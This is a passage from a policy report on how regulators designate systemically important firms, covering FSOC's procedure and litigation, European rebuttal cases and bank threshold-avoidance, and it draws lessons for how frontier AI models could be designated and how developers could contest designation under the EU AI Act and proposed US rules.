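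The proposal does not appear to be final yet. U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the council's July meeting said that members had heard a summary of the public comments and would keep working towards final guidance. For the September meeting, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) mentions votes only on the budget and the minutes. The 2023 guidance therefore seems to remain in force, although the council has unanimously proposed to replace it.

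None of these documents binds FSOC as a statute would. If it departs from its guidance, it has to acknowledge and explain the change. It has also promised to consult the public before amending the guidance, which slows each reversal but has not prevented any.

### Costs, benefits and the chance of distress

Under the proposal, FSOC could designate a company only if the expected benefits justified the expected costs. As part of this analysis, it would assess how likely the company was to get into serious financial trouble. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) links both requirements to the court decision that overturned MetLife's designation.

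A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the second requirement. Suppose a company's failure would cost the economy $500 billion, designation would halve the chance of failure, and the stricter rules would cost $500 million a year. If the company has a 1 percent chance of failing in any year, designation lowers it to 0.5 percent and saves an average of $2.5 billion a year, five times what it costs. If the chance is only 0.1 percent, designation saves $250 million a year and fails the test. The savings equal the cost at 0.2 percent, or one failure in 500 years. Nobody has enough data to tell whether a company would fail once in 300 years or once in 700.

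FSOC partly recognises this problem. In the Federal Register notice, it says it would not have to find that distress was reasonably likely, and would explain any benefits or costs it could not quantify. It could also use market measures such as SRISK to estimate the benefits. The costs are uncertain too, because the Federal Reserve writes the detailed rules for a company only after FSOC has designated it. For companies that resemble banks, FSOC might estimate the costs from those of the rules for banks with at least $250 billion in assets.

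The best argument for the requirement is that designation is expensive, and not only for the company. If a company is one of a few lenders in a market, stricter rules might make credit there scarcer or more expensive. A council that never estimates such effects could do more harm than good without noticing. But an analysis that has to include a very small and very uncertain probability can support almost any conclusion, so the requirement may constrain FSOC less than its supporters hope. The analysis also gives a company that wants to fight its designation another number to dispute.

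The proposal would give companies a chance to avoid designation. After the preliminary review, FSOC would identify what the company or its regulators could do about the threat, and would generally expect them to deal with it within 180 days. This would have helped GE Capital, which learned what to sell only from its designation decision. The extra step would delay designations, although FSOC would keep its separate power to act in an emergency.

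The proposal would also, for the first time, treat obstacles to economic growth and economic security as possible risks to financial stability. FSOC would ask whether regulation imposes "undue burdens", which would give it more discretion to recommend looser rules, but the higher bar for designation would give it less room to designate companies.

### Regulating firms or activities

The proposal's biggest change is that FSOC would begin with an activities-based approach, looking for risky products and practices across the whole market and asking existing regulators to deal with them. If a regulator did too little, FSOC could ask it in writing for a plan, or publicly recommend stricter rules. It would consider designating a company only if these efforts did not work. CREFC's *FSOC Proposes Changes to Nonbank “Systemically Important” Designation* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent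 presenting this approach as an alternative to singling out individual firms.

Regulating an activity, rather than designating individual firms, works well when many firms do the same dangerous thing. Suppose ten funds borrow heavily to buy the same kind of bond. If FSOC designates only the largest, the other nine can carry on, and the largest fund's investors can move their money to them. A borrowing limit for all ten would deal with the whole risk without putting one fund at a disadvantage. The funds' usual regulator could also enforce it without involving the Federal Reserve.

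Regulating by activity works less well when the danger comes from a company's combination of activities. Before its rescue in 2008, AIG sold insurance, lent securities and guaranteed complicated mortgage investments, and different authorities supervised different parts of the group. A rule for each activity might have left nobody responsible for the combined risk. FSOC's recommendations to other regulators are not binding, and if no regulator has authority over an activity, the council can only ask Congress to act. The Federal Register notice acknowledges that starting with activities may delay action against a threat that designation would address more effectively.

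Companies that FSOC might designate tend to prefer the activities-based approach. ICI, which represents investment funds, welcomed the proposal. IAA, a trade body for investment advisers, has joined other groups in arguing that designation should be a last resort. This preference suggests that they expect recommendations to other regulators to burden them less than designation would, though they may still be right about competition between similar firms.

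International regulators made a similar change for insurers. In 2013 the FSB published a list of nine global systemically important insurers, chosen with a scoring method similar to the one for banks, and it last updated the list in 2016. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors adopted a "holistic framework" for the whole sector in 2019, and the FSB suspended the list and then abandoned it in December 2022. Under the framework, supervisors watch for risks that build up across the sector and can apply stricter measures to any insurer whose activities warrant them. They still collect data on large individual insurers.

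This approach probably suits insurance better than banking, because customers usually can't withdraw money from an insurer as quickly as from a bank, and much of the danger comes from many insurers holding similar investments. But outsiders can no longer check a list to see which insurers get extra attention, or ask why a particular one is missing. The FSB kept the option of publicly identifying an individual insurer as systemically important, so it can still use some judgment about single firms.

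### Does the threat of designation work?

Defenders of wide discretion argue that a fixed set of indicators will always miss something. The scoring methods for banks could not have identified Silicon Valley Bank, and a nonbank may be dangerous for reasons that no regulator has thought to measure. A council with an open-ended test can act on a new kind of danger without waiting for Congress. Schwarcz and Zaring add that the threat of designation changes how companies and regulators behave, even if the council rarely uses its power.

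GE Capital's sales are one piece of the evidence cited. AIG also cut its total debt, short-term debt, derivatives and securities lending, some of them significantly, before FSOC released it from designation. The insurance industry as a whole reportedly took steps to make designation less likely. The evidence cited also includes regulatory changes, namely new Securities and Exchange Commission rules to make money market funds more stable and reforms in state insurance regulation.

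This evidence is stronger for companies that FSOC had already designated than for others. GE Capital and AIG were paying the costs of designation and had FSOC's official explanations of its concerns, so their behaviour shows that companies will change to escape the label. It does not show that a company without the label avoided risks because it feared getting it. The changes by regulators fit the theory better, but the memory of 2008 and other political pressure also gave regulators reason to act.

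A threat also has to be believable. FSOC has not designated a firm for more than a decade, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. No nonbank has had the label since October 2018, when the council released Prudential, the last of the four. A group of federal inspectors general examined December 2019 to July 2024 in CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (July 2026). FSOC's designations committee was supposed to meet every quarter but did not meet once in that time, because the council had not selected any company for designation.

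Regulators may have dealt with the risks in other ways during those years. FSOC's member agencies told the inspectors that the council could do its job without the committee's meetings, and two other committees kept monitoring risks. The inspectors suggested changing the committee's charter so that it has to meet only when a company is under in-depth review. Still, a finance company would have had little reason to fear designation. The looser guidance of 2023 produced no designations either, so whether officials want to use the power seems to matter more than how the guidance describes it.

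Critics are right that the system is political, but the bigger effect of politics has been that nobody uses the power at all. The usual fear was that officials would pick on companies they disliked. Schwarcz and Zaring argued in 2017 that the council's varied membership and voting rules would restrain it better than strict court review or a cost-benefit test. Those features make rash designations harder, but they can't force a reluctant council to act.

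The complaint about unpredictability is also justified. A company cannot calculate whether FSOC will designate it, and the meaning of "threat" has changed with the guidance. But a company does not need a formula if FSOC tells it about specific risks and gives it time to reduce them, as it would under the 2026 proposal.

### Judgment about AI models

The European Commission has more room to use judgment than the Basel Committee but less than FSOC. The Basel standard reserves overrides for exceptional cases, while the AI Act sets no such limit on the Commission's power to designate models below the compute threshold. Annex XIII gives the Commission about as much freedom as FSOC's ten factors give FSOC. But the Annex XIII factors are public, and EU law requires the Commission to give reasons for its decisions. Even if the Commission never designated a model, the compute threshold would still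 cover the largest ones.

The NSA director has wider discretion under Executive Order 14409 than FSOC has under Dodd-Frank, at least in procedure, because there is no vote and the director does not have to publish the test or any reasons. This discretion matters more because the arrangement is less voluntary in practice than it is on paper.

The FRONTIER Act may leave regulators too little room for judgment, because it relies on thresholds and gives officials no power to add a model or developer to a tier. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that turns out to be exceptionally good at cyberattacks. The model would fall below the bill's threshold for a frontier model, and the Department of Commerce could not designate it as one. A narrow power to add such models, subject to a high standard and written reasons, would fill this gap without making every developer guess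 whether it is covered.

Published criteria would help developers even if the tests stay secret. The NSA could say, for example, that it looks for models that can break into well-protected networks without human help, and keep the tasks and cut-off classified. A developer could then run its own tests of the same ability and get a rough idea of whether its model would be labelled. Outsiders could also check whether the agency was using the label for some other purpose, such as getting early access to useful models.

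Regulators can give reasons for their decisions and still protect secret information. FSOC publishes an explanation of each final designation, with confidential business information removed. The NSA could do much the same by giving the developer a full classified explanation and publishing a short version that names the dangerous ability. If two similar models got different results, people would at least know which ability to ask about.

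A voting rule would make it less likely that one person's mistake or preference decides the outcome. The voting members would need to come from agencies with different interests, and some should have fixed terms that outlast a presidency, because FSOC's unanimous reversals suggest that the number of votes alone does not provide much independence. The Basel rule on the burden of proof would also be useful. An agency that wants to use a model itself, or a government that wants its own developers to stay ahead, should need stronger evidence to exempt a model than to cover it.

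Some of FSOC's procedure would work badly for AI. A finance company can sell a risky business within 180 days, but a developer cannot easily remove one ability from a trained model without affecting the rest. At the recent pace, the best models would gain about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in that time. If the developer had released the model's weights, nobody could recall them. A shorter period, with restrictions on release until it ends, would work better.

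A cost-benefit test would also be harder to apply to frontier AI than to finance, where regulators can at least study past failures. An estimate of how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe would be even less reliable than the estimates in the example above. Without such an estimate, officials could still compare the costs of different duties and choose the cheaper of two that work equally well.

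Activities-based rules also have a place in AI. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen all orders for dangerous sequences, regardless of which AI model, if any, the customer used. This would cover models that no official had examined. Activities-based rules would not help much against a model that can attack thousands of different computer systems, because there is no single point at which to check for misuse.

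In some years, FSOC's designations committee never met. To prevent similar inaction on AI, the law could also require officials to vote by a fixed date on any model whose test score is high enough to start an investigation, and to publish the result. They could still vote not to designate the model.

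## Hearings, rebuttals and court review

Officials can designate a company wrongly, so the company needs a way to challenge the decision. American law gives a financial company a hearing before the final vote, the right to sue afterward, and a review every year. Some European laws let a company argue that it should not be designated even though it meets a numerical threshold. All of these procedures take time, and delay matters more for AI models than for insurance companies.

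### From first notice to lawsuit

FSOC's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Guidance for Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* sets out the current procedure. The council tells a company that it is under review at least 60 days before voting on whether to examine it in depth. During this preliminary stage, the company can submit information and meet staff, who should tell it which risks they have found so far. If the council votes to continue, it sends the company a formal notice and a request for internal data. The council does not intend to name the company publicly before a final decision.

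The later steps have deadlines, mostly set out in FSOC's *Proposed and final determinations; notice and opportunity for an evidentiary hearing*:

- The company has at least 30 days to submit written arguments after the formal notice.
- FSOC tells the company when its evidence is complete, and then has 180 days to propose a designation. If it misses this deadline, it must start again with a new notice.
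- The company has 30 days to request a hearing after it receives the proposal and the reasons for it.
- FSOC must schedule the hearing within 30 days of the request, and decide within 60 days of the hearing.
- The company then has 30 days to sue, either in its home district or in Washington.

The steps from proposal to final decision take at most 120 days, unless the company asks for more time. But FSOC has no deadline for gathering its evidence, and this can take much longer than all the other steps combined.

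The hearing gives a firm limited protection. It is private, the council can insist on written arguments only, and its members have already voted for the proposal. Prudential and MetLife both had hearings and lost, by votes of 7–2 and 9–1. The Washington Legal Foundation's *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2018) argued that MetLife's hearing was not meaningful or fair enough to satisfy constitutional due process, but no court ruled on this.

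In an emergency, FSOC can vote to waive the usual notice and hearing. It must tell the company within 24 hours. The company then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the council has 15 days to hold it and another 30 to decide, for a total of up to 55 days.

FSOC must review each designation at least once a year. Releasing a company requires the same two-thirds majority as designating it, so with all ten seats filled, a company stays designated even if six members want to release it.

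### MetLife v. FSOC

FSOC told MetLife on 16 July 2013 that it was considering designating the company. Over the next 14 months, staff met the company's representatives 12 times and MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages. FSOC proposed the designation on 4 September 2014, held a hearing on 3 November and voted to designate MetLife on 18 December, 17 months after the notice. MetLife sued on 13 January 2015, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*.

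FSOC started by assuming that MetLife was close to insolvency and then traced how its distress might spread to other firms. Firms with money at stake in MetLife could suffer losses. MetLife might also have to sell assets quickly, which would lower the prices of similar assets that other firms held.

To measure the possible losses, FSOC added up what other firms had at stake. It refused to subtract $48.7 billion for collateral, the assets that creditors could take if MetLife did not pay. It reasoned that creditors might sell those assets in a hurry, so collateral would only move the damage from one channel to the other. FSOC did not estimate the damage through either channel. For example, it said that investors in $30.6 billion of one type of security "could sustain losses", but did not say how much they might lose.

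District Judge Rosemary Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, struck down the designation on 30 March 2016. Under Dodd-Frank, a judge may ask only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious". This usually favours the agency, which has to show that it considered the relevant factors and gave a rational explanation, not that it reached the best answer. FSOC lost on three points:

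- **Likelihood of distress.** In its 2012 guidance, FSOC had said that three of its six categories of analysis would assess how vulnerable a company was to distress. For MetLife it used all six to assess only the effects of distress. An agency may change its policy if it admits the change and gives good reasons, but FSOC insisted that nothing had changed.
- **Size of the damage.** The guidance required damage severe enough to hurt the broader economy significantly. FSOC assumed that the losses would be that large without projecting them.
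- **Cost.** FSOC refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court had ruled that the environmental regulator could not ignore cost when deciding whether a regulation was "appropriate". Dodd-Frank tells FSOC to consider other "risk-related factors" that it deems appropriate. Collyer counted cost among them, partly because billions of dollars in new costs might make MetLife itself more fragile.

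Collyer rejected one of MetLife's arguments, that it was ineligible for designation because more than 30 percent of its assets were abroad.

Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew complained that the court had "imposed new requirements that Congress never enacted" (JD Supra, 2016). The Constitutional Accountability Center argued that FSOC could hardly weigh the costs, because the Federal Reserve decides only after designation which standards will apply. Schwarcz and Zaring, who also filed briefs in the case, call the cost requirement controversial.

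The critics have a good case on cost. The environmental statute made "appropriate" part of its basic test for whether to regulate, whereas Dodd-Frank uses the word only in a catch-all item at the end of a list of risks. Any cost estimate would also have been partly guesswork. Still, FSOC could have given a rough range, and it never answered the argument that the costs might weaken MetLife.

The ruling on the guidance is harder to fault, and it required less of FSOC. The council could have announced that it no longer assessed the likelihood of distress and explained why, as it did when it rewrote the guidance in 2023.

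The appeal never produced a ruling. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard arguments on 24 October 2016. On 2 August 2017, after a new president had taken office, it put the case on hold at MetLife's request, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2018). The two sides jointly asked the court to dismiss the appeal on 18 January 2018, and Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that most of FSOC's voting members had recommended this (Insurance Journal (2018)). The court dismissed it on 23 January, four and a half years after MetLife's first notice. No higher court has decided whether FSOC must consider costs, and other judges do not have to follow Collyer's ruling.

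### How the other three companies got out

GE Capital got out of its designation by changing its business. When FSOC designated it on 8 July 2013, it was the largest participant in the American market for commercial paper, a form of short-term company debt, with $43 billion outstanding. FSOC feared that trouble at GE Capital could set off a run on the money market funds that held this debt. From early 2015, the company met FSOC staff to discuss its planned changes and how far they might reduce the risk.

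The final review took only about three months. FSOC's *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Rescission of Its Determination* (2016) records that it began on 18 March 2016, that GE Capital asked for release on 31 March, and that the council voted to release it on 28 June. The company had cut its assets by more than half, moved away from short-term funding and stopped lending to American consumers and small businesses. The vote was unanimous, according to the Treasury Department's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Announces Rescission of Nonbank Financial Company Designation* (2016).

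AIG's release, on 29 September 2017, owed less to changes made after designation. AIG had done most of its shrinking before it was designated in 2013, and Kress, in *The Last SIFI*, puts the reduction since then at only about 10 percent. FSOC also cited AIG's very low SRISK, the measure based on share prices. But SRISK had already fallen close to zero by 2013, so it can't explain why FSOC designated AIG that year and released it four years later.

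FSOC designated Prudential on 19 September 2013 and released it on 16 October 2018, after a review that began in May 2016. While it was designated, Prudential's assets grew by 17 percent, its derivatives by 37 percent and its repurchase agreements, a kind of short-term borrowing, by 45 percent. But FSOC now believed that fewer customers would cash in their policies during a crisis than it had assumed in 2013, so Prudential would have to sell fewer assets and would do less damage to markets.

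Kress argues that FSOC's release of Prudential was illegal. FSOC had promised that its yearly reviews would focus on material changes in the company or its markets, but in this case it mainly revised its original opinion. Part of its evidence was how few AIG customers had cashed in their policies in 2008, when the government bailout was protecting AIG. FSOC also set aside Prudential's SRISK, the third highest of any American financial company, a year after citing AIG's SRISK as a reason to release AIG.

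FSOC's position has some merit, because a yearly review would be much less useful if the council could never correct a mistake, and a company should not have to wait for its business to change when the original analysis was wrong. Watt (2018) voted for release, though he objected in *Prudential Financial Inc Member Views* that the council should have considered both of the statute's tests. But Dodd-Frank allows release when a company "no longer meets" the standards, which suggests that something about the company or its markets must have changed. At the least, FSOC should have explained why it departed from its promise, as Collyer had required in MetLife's case.

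No court reviewed Prudential's release from designation, because Dodd-Frank gives only the company the right to sue and Prudential had no reason to. Court review therefore protects companies from wrongful designation but does little to protect the public when regulators release a company they should have kept under supervision.

### Rebutting a number in Europe

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the eurozone's "significant" banks and leaves most others to national authorities. A bank normally counts as significant once its assets exceed €30 billion, but the law makes an exception for "particular circumstances". Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg, a development bank owned by a German state, had roughly €70 billion in assets. It argued that it was low-risk and state-backed, and that German authorities could supervise it well enough.

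The ECB rejected this in September 2014, and the bank applied to the ECB's Administrative Board of Review. The board's five experts work for neither the ECB nor a national supervisor. A bank has one month to apply, and the board has up to two months to check whether the decision followed the law and the proper procedure. Its opinion does not bind the ECB, which must take a new decision but may repeat the old one. The board found the decision lawful in November, the ECB confirmed it in January 2015, and the bank sued in March.

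The EU's General Court dismissed the case in May 2017, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment on 8 May 2019. The bank had to prove that German authorities would achieve the law's aims better than the ECB, not just that their supervision would be adequate. It had not tried to prove this, so it would have lost even if everything it said about its low risk was true. Seven weeks after the Court of Justice's judgment, the bank left ECB supervision anyway because new EU legislation exempted it by name.

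ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, tried to rebut a similar presumption under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. The act presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it exceeds thresholds for size and number of users. ByteDance exceeded them, but argued that its market value came mostly from China and that TikTok was smaller than its main rivals. The European Commission designated it on 5 September 2023. ByteDance sued in November, failed in February 2024 to get its duties suspended, and lost in the General Court on 17 July after a fast-track procedure. The court found some errors in the Commission's reasoning, but none that changed the result, and ByteDance appealed. On the day it designated ByteDance, the Commission accepted rebuttals for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser, and did not designate them even though they met the thresholds.

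### Article 52 of the AI Act

Article 52 of the AI Act similarly lets the provider of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations present "sufficiently substantiated" arguments with its notification that, because of the model's specific characteristics, it exceptionally does not pose systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands. The wording closely resembles that of the Digital Markets Act, so EU courts would probably place the burden of proof on the provider here too.

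The two-week deadline for notification may fall before training ends, so a provider may have to argue about the abilities of an unfinished model. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, whereas the Digital Markets Act gives the Commission 45 working days to designate a company that meets the thresholds.

A provider's most promising argument is probably that its model lags well behind the leaders, since the Act's definition is relative to them. A model trained with just over 10²⁵ operations may be far from the frontier by late 2026, and its provider could use benchmark results to show this. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, regard the relative definition as a flaw, because a less advanced model can also do widespread harm if institutions rely on it heavily.

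A provider whose model was designated by the Commission itself can also ask for a reassessment six months after the decision, and again six months after any refusal, but must give objective, detailed and new reasons. Prudential could hardly have met that condition, because its business had only grown. Article 52 does not give this right to a provider whose model is covered because of its compute, even though such a model also falls further behind the leading models every month.

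As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any decision on a rebuttal or any designation of a model below the threshold. This may be because providers had less reason to contest a classification before the Commission's power to fine them began in August. A provider that loses can challenge the decision in the General Court, but its duties continue during the case unless the court suspends them.

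### Contesting a decision in the United States

The FRONTIER Act would give developers a hearing only on emergency orders. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could use these orders to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would require only a preliminary finding and expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it.

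The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to the federal district court in Washington, and from there to the D.C. Circuit. In Landeskreditbank's case, the burden of proof was on the bank. The difference makes sense because the bank was contesting closer supervision, while an emergency order could stop a developer from using its own model. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

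A developer that disagrees about its tier has no comparable procedure, because it assesses itself and there is no official decision to appeal. The dispute would probably reach a court only if the government sought a penalty, which for most breaches could be up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer in doubt would have to comply or risk that penalty. The bill could solve this fairly easily by letting developers ask for a binding answer in advance.

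Executive Order 14409 lets a developer ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", but it sets no deadline for officials to reply and provides no way to appeal. Wilson Sonsini concludes that developers have limited ability to challenge a finding because the record is classified and the order does not define the standard.

A lawsuit would face another obstacle, because American courts generally review agency decisions only if they have legal consequences. On paper, this label leads only to requests, which the government could argue the developer is free to ignore. That argument would be weaker if the label began to impose other burdens. For example, Wilson Sonsini considers a covered model a strong candidate for export controls.

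MetLife won largely because FSOC had published guidance that a judge could compare with its decision. If the NSA director publishes no criteria, outsiders cannot show that a finding departs from them. An agency that wants to avoid losing in court therefore has some reason to publish as little as possible, unless the law requires it to publish its criteria.

### Designations that outlast the models

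The table shows how long each company stayed designated before a release or a court ruling.

| Company | Designated | Outcome | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | September 2023 | General Court upheld it, July 2024 | 10 months |
| MetLife | December 2014 | Judge struck it down, March 2016 | 1 year 3 months |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | FSOC released it, June 2016 | 3 years |
| AIG | July 2013 | FSOC released it, September 2017 | 4 years 2 months |
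| Landeskreditbank | September 2014 | Court of Justice upheld it, May 2019 | 4 years 8 months |
| Prudential | September 2013 | FSOC released it, October 2018 | 5 years 1 month |

AI models change much faster. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November. FSOC took 17 months to designate MetLife after its first notice. At the recent pace, the best models would gain about 20 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in that time, more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. A process this slow would often reach a decision after the developer had moved on to another model.

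A late decision would still have some value, because an old model can be as dangerous as it was at release, particularly if anyone can download it. The developer would also learn from a ruling on one model how officials will treat the next. But judges may refuse to decide a case about a model that nobody uses any more, which would leave the same question unresolved for its successor.

FSOC partly solves this by extending a designation to any nonbank that takes over most of a designated company's assets or liabilities. The buyer can then ask for a review. GE Capital's designation also carried over when the company reorganised in 2015. An AI law could similarly presume that a designation covers any later model from the same developer that scores at least as high on the relevant test. Officials would not have to start again with every release, and the developer could still show that the new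 model lacked the dangerous ability.

### Duties during an appeal

If an appeal suspended every duty, almost any developer would gain by appealing. Even ByteDance's fast-track case took eight months, much longer than GPT-6 Astra remained OpenAI's newest model. If all duties stayed in force during an appeal, a developer barred from releasing its model would gain little by winning after the model was out of date. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order followed by one final order could last 135 days, which is short by the standards of financial regulation but still longer than Astra was OpenAI's newest model.

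Whether a duty should apply during an appeal probably depends on what it requires. Developers should continue to secure models against theft, report incidents and give testers access, because these measures help immediately and do limited harm if the designation turns out to be wrong. A wrongly imposed ban on release does far more harm, so a ban should expire quickly unless a judge or an independent panel confirms it.

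The slow system gave financial companies some protection, because the heaviest duties also arrived slowly. The Federal Reserve published its detailed standards for GE Capital in July 2015, two years after the designation. A similar delay for AI would make designation almost pointless, so the duties need to be ready before officials designate anyone.

### Faster review and secret evidence

Review can be much faster than it was for MetLife. The ECB's board has two months, and FSOC's emergency timetable adds up to 55 days. Many disputes about a model would also be narrower than MetLife's, which required a forecast of how an insurer's troubles would spread through the economy. If a duty depends only on whether a model can do certain things, a panel could have a second team repeat the tests. OpenAI took a little over three weeks to settle its doubts about Astra's cyber ability, so a limit of about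 a month seems realistic for a panel with full access to the model.

A panel that has to rule within a month will sometimes miss things that 21,000 pages of evidence would have revealed. It could reduce the harm from these mistakes by making its first ruling provisional and reopening the case if either side found new evidence.

Classified tests make a fair review harder. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the President had ordered a company to sell its wind farms on national security grounds. The D.C. Circuit held that the company had a right to see and respond to the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence. Judges can read classified evidence in private, but they would probably miss flaws that the developer's engineers might notice immediately, such as a broken scoring script or a test that gives the model a hint.

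Officials could therefore show the full test record to a few of the developer's staff who hold security clearances, and they could challenge the result without telling their colleagues what was in the test. Large developers that already do classified work for the government should find this fairly easy. A small laboratory may have no staff with clearances, and would then need an independent expert with one to examine the evidence on its behalf.

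## What financial firms do when they are near a threshold

Firms can avoid designation, rather than contest it, by staying below the threshold. Some banks do this by growing more slowly or selling assets. Others shrink only temporarily, around the date when regulators measure their size.

### Why a bank stops short

Suppose a bank must pay $20 million a year in compliance costs once its assets reach $10 billion, and its assets earn 1 percent a year before those costs. With $11 billion in assets, it would earn $110 million a year, or $90 million after compliance costs. If it stayed just under $10 billion, it would earn about $100 million, which is about $10 million more.

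| Size the bank would otherwise choose | Profit if it crosses | Profit just under $10 billion | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.5 billion | $85 million | $100 million | Stay under |
| $11.5 billion | $95 million | $100 million | Stay under |
| $12 billion | $100 million | $100 million | No difference |
| $13 billion | $110 million | $100 million | Cross |

At a profit of 1 percent on each extra dollar, a bank that crosses the $10 billion threshold must grow by $2 billion to cover the yearly cost of $20 million. We should therefore expect a cluster of banks just below $10 billion (economists call this bunching) and few between $10 billion and $12 billion.

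Banks stop growing just below the $10 billion threshold because crossing it triggers the whole cost at once. If they instead paid 0.2 cents a year for each dollar of assets above $10 billion, a bank with $20 billion would still pay $20 million, but one with $11 billion would pay only $2 million. Each extra dollar would still earn 0.8 cents after the charge, so banks would keep growing.

The example probably understates the problem, because a bank usually takes its best opportunities first and earns less on the last dollars it adds. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) includes these diminishing returns in its model of how banks choose their size. In a similar model with the same $20 million cost and an average profit of 1 percent, even a bank that would otherwise hold $17 billion does better by staying under $10 billion.

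Many banks that stay below a threshold are only postponing the cost, because they will eventually grow past it. *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* found that banks slowed their growth as they approached $10 billion, mainly by taking in deposits more slowly. They then sped up as they crossed, mainly by buying other banks. This makes sense because an acquisition lets a bank skip the sizes at which crossing would lower its profit. In the example, a cost of $20 million takes a fifth of the profit of a $10 billion bank but only a tenth of the profit of a $20 billion bank.

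### Bunching at $10 billion and $50 billion

Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a bank that crossed $10 billion in assets had to run yearly stress tests, accept a cap on its debit card fees, report to a new consumer regulator and set up a risk committee. At $50 billion, it faced the heavier rules for systemically important banks.

Alvero and colleagues compared the sizes of American banks before and after the Dodd-Frank Act, using about 40,000 quarterly observations from 2001 to 2019. Before the act, there were 109 banks with assets between $10 billion and $11 billion for every 100 with assets between $9 billion and $10 billion. Afterwards there were only 42. They found a similar change at $50 billion, but no bunching just below $20 billion or $40 billion, so a general preference for round numbers does not explain the result. The bunching weakened when Congress relaxed some of the rules in 2018.

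This is good evidence that the law caused the bunching, but it cannot show how much each rule contributed, since several begin at the same size. The cap on card fees probably matters a lot, because both the cap and much of the bunching at $10 billion remained after 2018.

Alvero and colleagues estimate from the amount of bunching that the rules cost a bank 0.41 percent of its yearly profits when it crosses $10 billion and another 0.11 percent when it crosses $50 billion. A $50 billion bank would therefore pay about $4.2 million a year, enough to employ 52 compliance officers. Industry surveys gave much higher figures, such as 1.8 percent and 9.9 percent of profits, but banks that answer these surveys have a reason to exaggerate.

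However, the low estimate depends heavily on the assumption that a bank earns very little on its last dollars of assets. In the model, a bank that would otherwise hold about $11 billion gives up almost $1 billion of assets to avoid a cost of roughly $0.7 million a year. If those assets earned the average 1.6 percent instead, the same behaviour would imply a cost of about $15 million a year, or about 20 times as much. The assumption is reasonable, but a legislator should treat the estimate as a rough guide.

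Borrowers pay part of the cost when banks avoid crossing a threshold. In *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018) found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly than other banks and charged higher interest rates. We would expect slower growth if banks were trying to delay crossing, though any one bank may grow slowly for other reasons. The effect on the whole economy seems small. Alvero and colleagues estimate that the Dodd–Frank Act reduced the output of firms that depend on bank loans by about 0.02 percent.

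Small banks respond to thresholds too. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law on lending to local communities, a bank's year-end assets determined whether it counted as large. Cespedes (2022) studied banks' avoidance of the $250 million threshold.

The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* says asset thresholds are objective and transparent and leave little room for regulatory arbitrage, but it warns of "cliff" effects. The bunching suggests that thresholds leave more room for arbitrage than the report says.

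### Shrinking for the end of the year

Global banks have a cheaper way to lower their scores, because the Basel Committee takes most of its figures from a single date, the end of each bank's financial year. A bank can shrink shortly before that date and grow again afterwards, a practice known as window dressing.

Derivatives are well suited to lowering a bank's score. Suppose a bank holds 8 percent of all the over-the-counter derivatives in the sample, which adds about 53 points to its score. If it cuts them by a fifth and other banks' holdings stay the same, it loses about 10 points. A bank that would have scored 236 then scores 226 and drops one bucket. If it has €1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets, it needs €5 billion less capital from shareholders.

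Lowering its score may cost a bank very little. The score includes the notional amount of the bank's derivatives, and banks can often cancel contracts that offset each other. Suppose a bank pays a fixed interest rate on €1 billion under one contract and receives the same rate on €1 billion under another. Cancelling both removes €2 billion of notional amount and hardly changes the bank's exposure to interest rates.

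Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020), in *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?*, examined how each indicator changed in the fourth quarter. In the Federal Reserve's data for the study, derivatives fell by 13.4 percent, while total exposures fell by only 0.8 percent. In a longer paper, *How Do Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Capital Surcharges?*, Berry, Khan and Rezende (2021) found that the drop in derivatives was larger at G-SIBs than at other banks and grew after the surcharges began. Most of the drop came from interest rate swaps, contracts like those in the example above.

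Studies of European banks support this. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2022) found that systemically important banks cut a range of activities at year-end, and that the cuts were larger where banks had more to gain or could adjust more easily. *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?* (Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik, 2021) estimated EU banks' quarterly scores and found that they dipped at year-end. A later version of the paper estimated that these dips lowered capital requirements for up to 13 banks between 2014 and 2020, and kept three of them off the G-SIB list.

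These comparisons leave some doubt about the cause. G-SIBs trade more than other banks, and other new rules for them began at about the same time as the surcharges. Either difference could also explain a fall in December.

### Separating the rule from the season

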